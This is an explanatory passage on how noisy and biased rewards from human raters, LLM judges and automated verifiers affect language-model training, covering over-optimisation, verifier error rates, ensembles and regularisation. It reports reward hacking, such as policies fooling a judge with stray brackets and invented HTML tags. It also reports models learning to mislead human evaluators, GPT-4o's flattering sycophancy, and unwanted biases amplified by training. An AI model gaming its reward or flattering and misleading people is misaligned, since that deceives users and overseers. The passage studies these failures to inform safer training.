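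An automated judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it makes fewer random errors. If two people each mislabel a random 10% of pass/fail items, they agree on 82%, whereas a judge with no random errors agrees with each of them on 90%. A judge that makes no random errors but shares people's systematic ones would get the same 90%, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

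Labels are much less consistent when they record preferences between open-ended responses than when they record the easier comparison of an answer with a reference. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with the rankings of eight high-scoring reward models. For 26% of the labels, at most three models matched the human label. The share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness.

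The reward models were used as a proxy for good human judgement, so their disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people relabel 160 of the comparisons, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4), depending on the group of comparisons.

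The annotators' explanations help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. The team looked at labels that all eight reward models contradicted and that the new annotators also overturned, and attributed 64% of them to mislabelling. In one label that no reward model supported, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog. Where the three new annotators disagreed with each other, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of cases. Most of the rest involved taste (28%), different criteria (29%) or different thresholds for the same criterion (37%).

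Dropping every contested comparison from a dataset would therefore remove a lot of legitimate opinion along with a few mistakes. Yeh and colleagues' automatic cleaning method instead targets particular sources of unreliability. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 rather than people, a Llama model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data.

Automated raters also apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5 and Claude as graders of even-handedness, using the same instructions. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed, in which one answer was clearly more persuasive or avoided the request. The models appear to weigh parts of the instructions differently, so rerunning either model would not resolve the disagreement.

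Agreement also varies with the criterion, even for similar reward models trained on the same dataset. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained one reward model for each of three qualities of writing feedback. The correlation with human ratings was 0.87 for whether the feedback was specific to the story, 0.65 for whether following it would improve the story, and 0.54 for whether it identified the biggest problem. With separate human ratings of overall constructiveness, the correlation was 0.43 for the reward models and 0.38 for an ensemble of LLM judges.

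### Repeated grades from one judge

Automated raters, like human ones, can give the same item different grades. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert to grade short stories out of 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, the grades had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. The model writes out its reasoning before it grades, and each run samples different reasoning. Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduces such variation, but some borderline items can still get different verdicts between runs.

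Suppose the noise in the judge's grades is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the judge's long-run average is 5 points higher for one story than for another. The worse story then scores higher about 22% of the time if each story is graded once, and about 3% of the time if six grades are averaged for each. Ye and Benton average several grades per response for the smaller model that supplies the reward during training, and find that its rewards then match the expert model's more closely.

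Averaging repeated grades from the same judge brings the result closer to that judge's long-run average, which may still be far from the grade a human expert would give. A reward model normally returns the same score for the same input, as does a verifier that runs a fixed set of tests, so nearly all their error is systematic rather than random.

### What noise does to training and to selection

Policy-gradient training copes well with random error. Write the observed reward as r(y) + ε, where ε is fresh noise that averages zero for every response y. The expected update is then

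average of [ (r(y) + ε) · gradient of log π(y) ] = average of [ r(y) · gradient of log π(y) ],

because the noise term averages to zero. The policy moves in the right direction on average, but each update is less precise. If the noise varies as much as the rewards do around their baseline, the variance of the estimate roughly doubles, and the run needs about twice as many responses for the same precision.

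The noise has to average zero for each response separately. A judge that adds a point to every flattering response and subtracts one from every blunt response may have an average error of zero, but training on its scores will make the policy more flattering.

This result is exact only for the plain policy gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which includes the noise. If the noise and the true rewards have the same standard deviation, the scores' standard deviation is √2 times that of the true rewards, so the part of each advantage that comes from the true reward shrinks by about 29%. Prompts with noisier labels therefore get less weight.

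Noise affects best-of-n differently from training, because best-of-n picks the highest score. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores include normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average about 1.77 above the true value, even though the winner is no better than the other fifteen. In training, a score that is too high on one update tends to be offset by one that is too low later, but later scores can't correct a best-of-n choice that the user has already received.

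If the responses do differ in quality, selection still raises quality, but by less than it raises the score. With a standard deviation of 1 for both true quality and noise, the best-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 above the average response, but its true quality is only 1.25 above. Without noise, its true quality would be 1.77 above. Grading the selected response again gives an unbiased estimate, because the noise in the new grade didn't affect the selection. This doesn't work with a deterministic scorer, which repeats the first grade along with its error.

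The same distinction limits what more raters can achieve. If three raters each get a pass/fail label wrong 25% of the time, independently of each other, their majority is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 84%.

If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five raters is right about 90% of the time. But if the errors come from a quarter of the items that mislead every rater, the majority is right only 75% of the time, no matter how many raters vote.

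Repeated queries to an LLM judge usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 15% of the time on the rest, for the same overall accuracy of 75%. A majority of three queries raises the overall accuracy only to 79%. On the difficult items, it lowers accuracy from 15% to 6%, so repetition makes the judge more consistently wrong. (A reward model that developers fit to many noisy labels can average out some of the random errors, but it also learns the systematic ones.)

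### Youden's index and pass/fail rewards

For pass/fail labels, two error rates describe a source. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it passes a correct response, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Since a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, these are also the expected rewards for correct and incorrect responses. The gap between them is Youden's index, a measure from 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

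J = TPR − FPR.

A verifier that passes 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that passes everything or decides by coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, incorrect responses receive higher rewards on average than correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether verifier noise merely slows learning or changes where it ends up. Their simplest model considers one prompt and sorts all responses into correct and incorrect. Let p be the probability that the policy gives an incorrect response. Under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With learning rate η, p changes at the rate

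dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. One instance comes from the update, which contrasts correct responses with incorrect ones and so requires both. The other arises because a probability near 0 or 1 is hard to move.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. p falls towards 0 if J is positive, rises towards 1 if J is negative, and has no systematic movement if J is 0. Rad and colleagues call this change at J = 0 a phase transition. They conclude that noise with positive J affects how fast the model learns but not the final outcome.

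The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every correct response has the same chance of passing, and so does every incorrect one.
- The verifier draws its errors afresh each time, even for identical responses.
- Training uses small steps and fresh responses from the current policy.
- The policy sometimes gives a correct response at the start.
- There is no KL penalty.

Even under these assumptions, the rate can change a lot. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. With error rates of 25% in both directions, their equation does give half the noiseless speed when p is 50%, but it gives only a third at 10% and about a ninth at 1%, so the last few errors take a very long time to remove.

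With a KL penalty, noise also changes the final accuracy. In the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(J/β). With β = 0.25 and a starting accuracy of 50%, training raises accuracy to 98% with a perfect verifier (J = 1), but only to 77% with J = 0.3. In Rad and colleagues' analysis with a KL penalty, accuracy also settles between 0 and 1. When J is negative, the penalty prevents complete collapse, but accuracy still ends up below that of the reference policy.

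They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. A test suite checked whether each program was correct, and they then flipped its results at random. The model's accuracy on 594 separate problems was 12.8% before training. The table gives the average over five runs for each setting.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate (1 − TPR) | Accuracy after training |
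|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is clear. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind, so it doesn't establish that noisy and clean runs eventually reach the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the long run. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. The researchers suggest that failing policies wrote overlong programs, which the training software cut off and scored zero, adding more false negatives.

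At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the late stages of learning, but under their formula for that stage, a verifier with no false negatives does better. The full equation explains the result better. When 12.8% of programs are correct, a verifier with no false positives passes very few programs, so its rewards have a smaller standard deviation, σ. This makes J/σ about 2.3 times as large as for a verifier with no false negatives, which passes 70% of wrong programs.

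### When the errors persist

Real verifiers mostly repeat their errors. A wrong program that passes a weak test suite will pass it every time. This violates the assumption that errors are independent from one check to the next.

Suppose a policy is correct 20% of the time, and a verifier passes 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones. Among the responses that pass, 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16) = 53% are correct, so a policy trained to reproduce them is correct 53% of the time. The effect of further rounds depends on whether the verifier repeats its errors, even though J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in either case. If its errors are independent in each round, accuracy reaches 84% after the second round and approaches 100% with more. If the errors persist, every response that passed the first time passes again, and accuracy stays at 53%.

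Persistent errors may also concentrate in one kind of task. For example, 80% of the problems in a mathematics dataset might have whole-number answers, which the checker grades with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The other 20% ask for exact fractions, but the stored answers are rounded decimals, so the checker passes only 30% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. J is 0.9 for the whole numbers and −0.4 for the fractions. If the policy starts at 50% accuracy on both, the pooled TPR is 82% and the pooled FPR is 18%, so the overall J is still high, at 0.64.

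If we apply Rad and colleagues' model to each group separately, accuracy rises towards 100% on the whole numbers and falls towards 0% on the fractions. Overall accuracy goes from 50% to 80% and the average reward from 0.50 to 0.90, so the run looks like a success. (In a real model, learning on one group would also affect the other.) A second audit would find J = 0.25, because nearly all the remaining wrong answers are fractions that the checker tends to pass. J depends on the policy's responses as well as on the verifier, so a value measured before training may not hold afterwards.

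Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the persistent errors of a test suite that people use for training. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more per task. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, rewarding it with the original tests in one arm and with only the extra tests in the other. Each arm had five runs of 400 GRPO steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, recording its method and criteria before the results existed.

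On held-out tasks, the model from the stricter arm passed the extra tests only 0.20 percentage points more often. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. Both arms improved on the starting model. The original suite was better than chance overall, so these results agree with Rad and colleagues' prediction that training won't amplify wrong programs when J is positive.

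Errors were distributed very unevenly across tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded the tasks on which wrong programs passed. On those 77 tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO gave all of its positive advantage to wrong programs.

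A "false positive" here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives, using written rules and human decisions on individual tasks, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong code. Some of the others were correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected.

Zhang's evidence suggests that these rewards did so little damage because training mostly kept rewarding mistakes the model already made. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of false positives did not grow in 400 steps, or in 800-step runs with two other small models. In two of the three model families the share stayed flat, although under Rad and colleagues' model wrong responses should gradually disappear. Persistent errors would explain this, because GRPO gives a wrong program that always passes the same advantage as a correct one in the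 same group.

The study covers only small models, short programs and short runs. Its training reward was also misleading, because the arm with the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward with no measurable gain in ability. Zhang contrasts these natural errors with the errors that Egashira and colleagues (2026) injected into arithmetic tasks. In those experiments, systematic false positives caused outcomes ranging from an early plateau to collapse, and the damage depended on the pattern of errors rather than the overall rate.

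### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a verifier's error rates, they can try to undo the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. A correct response then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0 on average. The drawback is that dividing by J also amplifies the noise, by a factor of ten when J is 0.1.

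The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the gradient of each passing response by that rate (0.2 here) and the gradient of each failing response by the rate minus one (−0.8). Correct responses then have an average weight of 0 and incorrect ones −J, so the expected update is parallel to the noiseless one without any division.

Both corrections only shift and rescale the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore skip normalisation and use the corrected values directly in the update. With constant error rates and no KL penalty, the expected plain policy gradient already points in the right direction, at J times its noiseless length. Any benefit from the corrections must then come from something else, such as the balance with the KL penalty or the variance of the updates. The corrected method also computes advantages differently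 from ordinary GRPO, so it is hard to tell from comparing the two how much of the benefit comes from knowing the error rates.

In the team's experiments on mathematics problems, automated checks supplied all the rewards. When the team injected random errors at the rates above, both corrections brought most of the models close to the results of noiseless training. The backward correction became less effective when the team overestimated the error rates, while the forward correction was much less sensitive to such mistakes.

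A second set of experiments used a real rule-based checker. The team estimated its false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
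| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Switching from the checker to the LLM judge, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, lowered scores by 1.2 to 11.5 points and left the Llama model worse than before training. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that found large systematic errors in both rule-based checkers and LLM verifiers. In one dataset, over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. LLM verifiers passed 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

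The team also tested errors that broke the constant-rate assumption. The FPR was 20% for every format, but the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and an identical response to the same problem always got the same verdict. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, depending on the format. Because J was positive in both cases, Rad and colleagues' model predicts slower learning, but uncorrected GRPO reduced the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively.

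## What happens when a policy is optimised against each source

In Zhang's experiments, a leaky test suite did little damage because training mostly rewarded mistakes the model already made. Stronger optimisation can do more harm and lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the target reward falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

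Researchers had reported over-optimisation in language models by 2019, but measuring it takes a very large number of judgements, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. No person judged any of these responses, so a fall in this "gold reward" does not show that people would have liked the responses less.

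### The turning point

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the shape of the curve depends on the optimisation method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The gain in gold reward is then approximately

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a describes how fast the reward improves at first, and b how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the team calculated the KL divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n.

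Setting the derivative to zero gives a turning point of d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The constants in the table are invented.

| Method | a | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 (n ≈ 147) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
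| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

Reducing b by a fifth makes the best n almost ten times larger. But the peak is fairly flat. With the constants in the first row, raising n from 147 to 1,000 lowers the gain only from 1.00 to 0.95, and at n = 60,000 it is still 0.66.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a much better test than fitting existing data. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

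In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the experiments covered only those two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is of little use in setting one for the other.

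### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-style methods can over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the relationship between d and win rate for these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. GPT-4 chose the winners, so these results also lack human judgement. Adding a correction for length to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

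Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and derive two limits on how much any policy can gain.

The first limit comes from the KL budget K, the largest divergence the designers allow. Staying within K limits the gain to σ√(2K), which is roughly what one gets by choosing the best of e^K random responses. The second comes from the data. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a given prompt. Labels provide no information about the rest. Together these give

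gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

With p = 1% and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 5.3, so a KL budget above 5.3 can't raise the limit on the gain. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 9.9 and the limit by 37%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. The inequality limits the gain but doesn't imply that the reward will fall at larger KL budgets.

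They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward followed the square root of log M with an R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The result also held approximately when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels and then kept those labels fixed. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

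Here M is the number of comparisons that reflect the target reward, possibly with random noise. A million labels from an LLM judge would support a larger KL budget for satisfying that judge, but not for satisfying doctors who systematically disagree with it.

### Why label noise makes over-optimisation worse

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared over-optimisation with human and simulated raters. They collected preferences between responses to 10,000 instructions from three sources:

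- crowdworkers
- a single GPT-4 prompt
- a pool of 13 prompts for three OpenAI models, with 25% of the resulting labels flipped at random

The team fitted a reward model to each set of labels and optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains the policy on the outputs that best-of-n selects. The same kind of rater that had supplied the labels then judged the results, but the simulated pool did so without random flips.

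With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results.

This difference did not show up in the agreement rates. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. But the human labels varied much more. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for repeated labels from the GPT-4 prompt.

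Dubois and colleagues varied the number of prompts and the label noise separately to find out which kind of variability mattered, using best-of-n and simulated win rates. Without flipped labels, win rates kept rising for both the single prompt and the pool of 13. Flipping labels produced most of the over-optimisation. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which win rates eventually fell.

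GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the outcome, so the steady gains show only that GPT-4's preference for the responses kept increasing. In human evaluations against an older OpenAI model, a PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the starting model and 55% for PPO with human labels. People judged only one checkpoint of the GPT-4-trained policy, so the result doesn't show when human approval would have peaked.

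Random flips did a lot of damage in AlpacaFarm, but Rad and colleagues found that random verifier errors mainly slow learning, as long as correct responses still pass more often than incorrect ones. The difference is that their verifier makes new errors each time, whereas AlpacaFarm's flips happen once, before the reward model learns from the labels.

Suppose a few responses end with an irrelevant proverb. Raters dislike this, and the proverb appears in only four comparisons, all of which it should lose. If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, there is a 5% chance that the proverb wins at least three of the four. Out of 200 equally rare bad habits, about ten would look like good ones. A reward model that fits these labels will reward those ten habits whenever they appear, and optimisation will make them common.

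Now suppose a judge with the same 25% error rate compares new responses throughout training. Responses with the proverb win about a quarter of their comparisons, so their average reward stays below that of the alternatives and the policy gradually stops using the proverb. The reward model's error persists because the model receives no new labels when the proverb becomes common.

More labels would help. If the proverb appeared in 40 comparisons instead of four, its chance of winning more than half would be below one in a thousand. Repeating the old labels wouldn't help. This explanation fits an experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which training a reward model four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold score after optimisation, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

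Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation even with noise-free labels, so label noise isn't its only cause. Their proxy reward models were smaller than the gold model and were trained on a limited dataset, so they still made errors. AlpacaFarm's reward models trained on noise-free labels presumably made errors too, but not enough to reverse the gains within 1,024 draws.

The effect of optimisation also depends on the kind of error in the reward. In the earlier best-of-16 example, where the errors were independent and normally distributed, selection still raised quality, though by only half as much as the score. Such errors make selection less effective but can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving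 higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

### Optimising for human approval

The reward model can be the weak point even when people supply all the labels, as in AlpacaFarm's human experiment. But people may also approve of the wrong responses. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between the labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their study. They treat a gold model's scores as the truth, so their experiments can't reveal the mismatch.

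The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. The simulated raters had similar preferences, at 64% and 63%. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average response length, from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra text was probably useful, but if a rater rewards length for its own sake, switching between these human and simulated raters won't remove the incentive to write more.

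Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained the models with automated rewards, and people judged only the outputs. These people had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems for which the researchers knew the correct answers. After RLHF, the models persuaded people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for programming.

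These figures are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Researchers who later reviewed the released code reported bugs that had made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, the company disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

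OpenAI reported that its checks had missed the new model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small-scale test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably contributed because it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed other things, including how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Its account is therefore good evidence that human approval can rise along with behaviour the developers don't want, but weaker evidence that the new reward caused that behaviour.

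Thumbs-up ratings differ from paid comparisons because users choose when to rate, see one response instead of two, and judge answers to their own questions, which are often about their own opinions. Adding these ratings to an existing reward therefore changes its source, even though both kinds of label come from people.

### Biases that come with better answers

Raters can also reinforce a bias that they don't like. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied what happens when a model's good answers also contain something unwanted. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to respond in two ways to prompts containing "can you". Some responses were helpful and safe but mentioned "AI" unnecessarily, while the rest were unhelpful or harmful but didn't mention it.

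GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the team kept the best and worst as a preference pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, the preferred response mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't. The reverse occurred in only 0.12%. But when two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it wasn't favouring the word itself. The preference labels didn't record the reasons for its choices, and the reward model trained on them preferred the response with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs.

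PPO and DPO both raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%, while best-of-16 raised it to 60%. Best-of-n produced similar results with nine other biases, including promotion of a particular brand, sexist claims and statements about the model's own survival.

Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 participants to check whether people would give similar labels. Each participant saw 50 prompts and chose the best and worst of four responses to each one. Of the 1,000 prompts, 993 produced usable answers.

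| Rater | Only the preferred response is biased | Only the rejected response is biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 0.12% |
| Survey participants | 36.1% | 1.3% |

The participants and GPT-4.1 often disagreed about individual responses, and they chose the same favourite for only 54% of prompts. Yet quality was correlated with the unwanted word in both sets of labels, so replacing the automated labels with human ones would have left most of the problem in place. The team didn't test this by training a policy on the human labels.

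An unbiased reward model didn't solve the problem either. The team ran best-of-n with four external reward models that preferred responses without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The share of biased responses still rose with n, because the policy's biased responses were actually better. Best-of-16 raised that share from 11% to 33% when the biased responses were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when the two types were about equally good.

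The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the researchers built the link between quality and bias into the policy. They say it is an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. They found a smaller effect in two models without the built-in link. Training those models with a reward model fitted to the biased labels raised the rate of mentions from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

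### Ensembles of reward models

If over-optimisation comes from one reward model's mistakes, asking several reward models may help. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and compared three ways to combine their scores:

- Mean: average the five scores.
- Worst case: take the lowest score.
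- Uncertainty-weighted: take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models score one response 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 0.2, and all score a second response 1.4. The first response has the higher mean score, 1.6 to 1.4, but the second has the higher worst-case score, 1.4 to 0.2, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score, 1.40 to 1.35 with λ = 0.5.

The team followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no over-optimisation in either version, but averaging failed to prevent it when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

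With PPO, ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough for the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores. With noisy labels and a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Ensembles work by detecting disagreement, so they can't correct mistakes that all members share. All five reward models were trained on the same labels, so a bias throughout those labels would affect them all. Hahm and colleagues tested three reward-model designs meant to resist exploitation. With the design that averages the parameters of several models, PPO still raised the share of biased responses to 100%, while the policy's win rate against the starting model exceeded 90%. The other two designs kept the share of biased responses to 59% and 67%, but their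 policies' win rates reached only 64% and 70%.

An ensemble also has settings that depend on the scale of the scores. If a new source multiplies every score by ten, the mean grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so λ has to shrink to a tenth of its old value. The worst-case rule has no λ, but it requires the models' scores to be comparable. If one model's arbitrary zero point makes all its scores ten points lower than the others', the rule will always use that model.

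### Gradient regularisation for judges and rule-based checks

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that false high scores are often fragile. An LLM judge may give a wrong answer full marks because of a particular arrangement of brackets, and a small change to the text would lose the marks. A good answer should still score well after a small change. The method therefore trains the policy to

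maximise (average reward) − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that small changes to the policy would change its reward a lot. The training algorithm estimates the effect of the penalty by calculating the policy gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once at slightly shifted ones. This made each update take 150 milliseconds instead of 60, a small cost compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

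The researchers compared the method with an ordinary KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one condition, a rule-based program supplied the reward. In the other, a small language model with access to the correct answer graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test answers were actually correct after training. Before training, accuracy was 3.0% for the smaller policy and 37.5% for the larger one.

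| Reward source | Policy parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy ended up far worse than before training. The penalty was essential for the larger policy with the judge, but slightly harmful with the program. A team that switched between these sources in either direction could therefore lose accuracy if it kept its old KL setting.

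Rule-based rewards also had problems. The program also gave points for correct formatting, and without a penalty the smaller policy focused too much on them. In another experiment with harder mathematics problems, accuracy on the most difficult questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Gradient regularisation improved both. The reward measured correctness accurately here, so the decline came from what the policy learned to focus on rather than from wrong labels.

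Gradient regularisation also beat the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The largest policy won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with gradient regularisation and 52.8% when trained with the KL penalty. No humans evaluated any of these policies.

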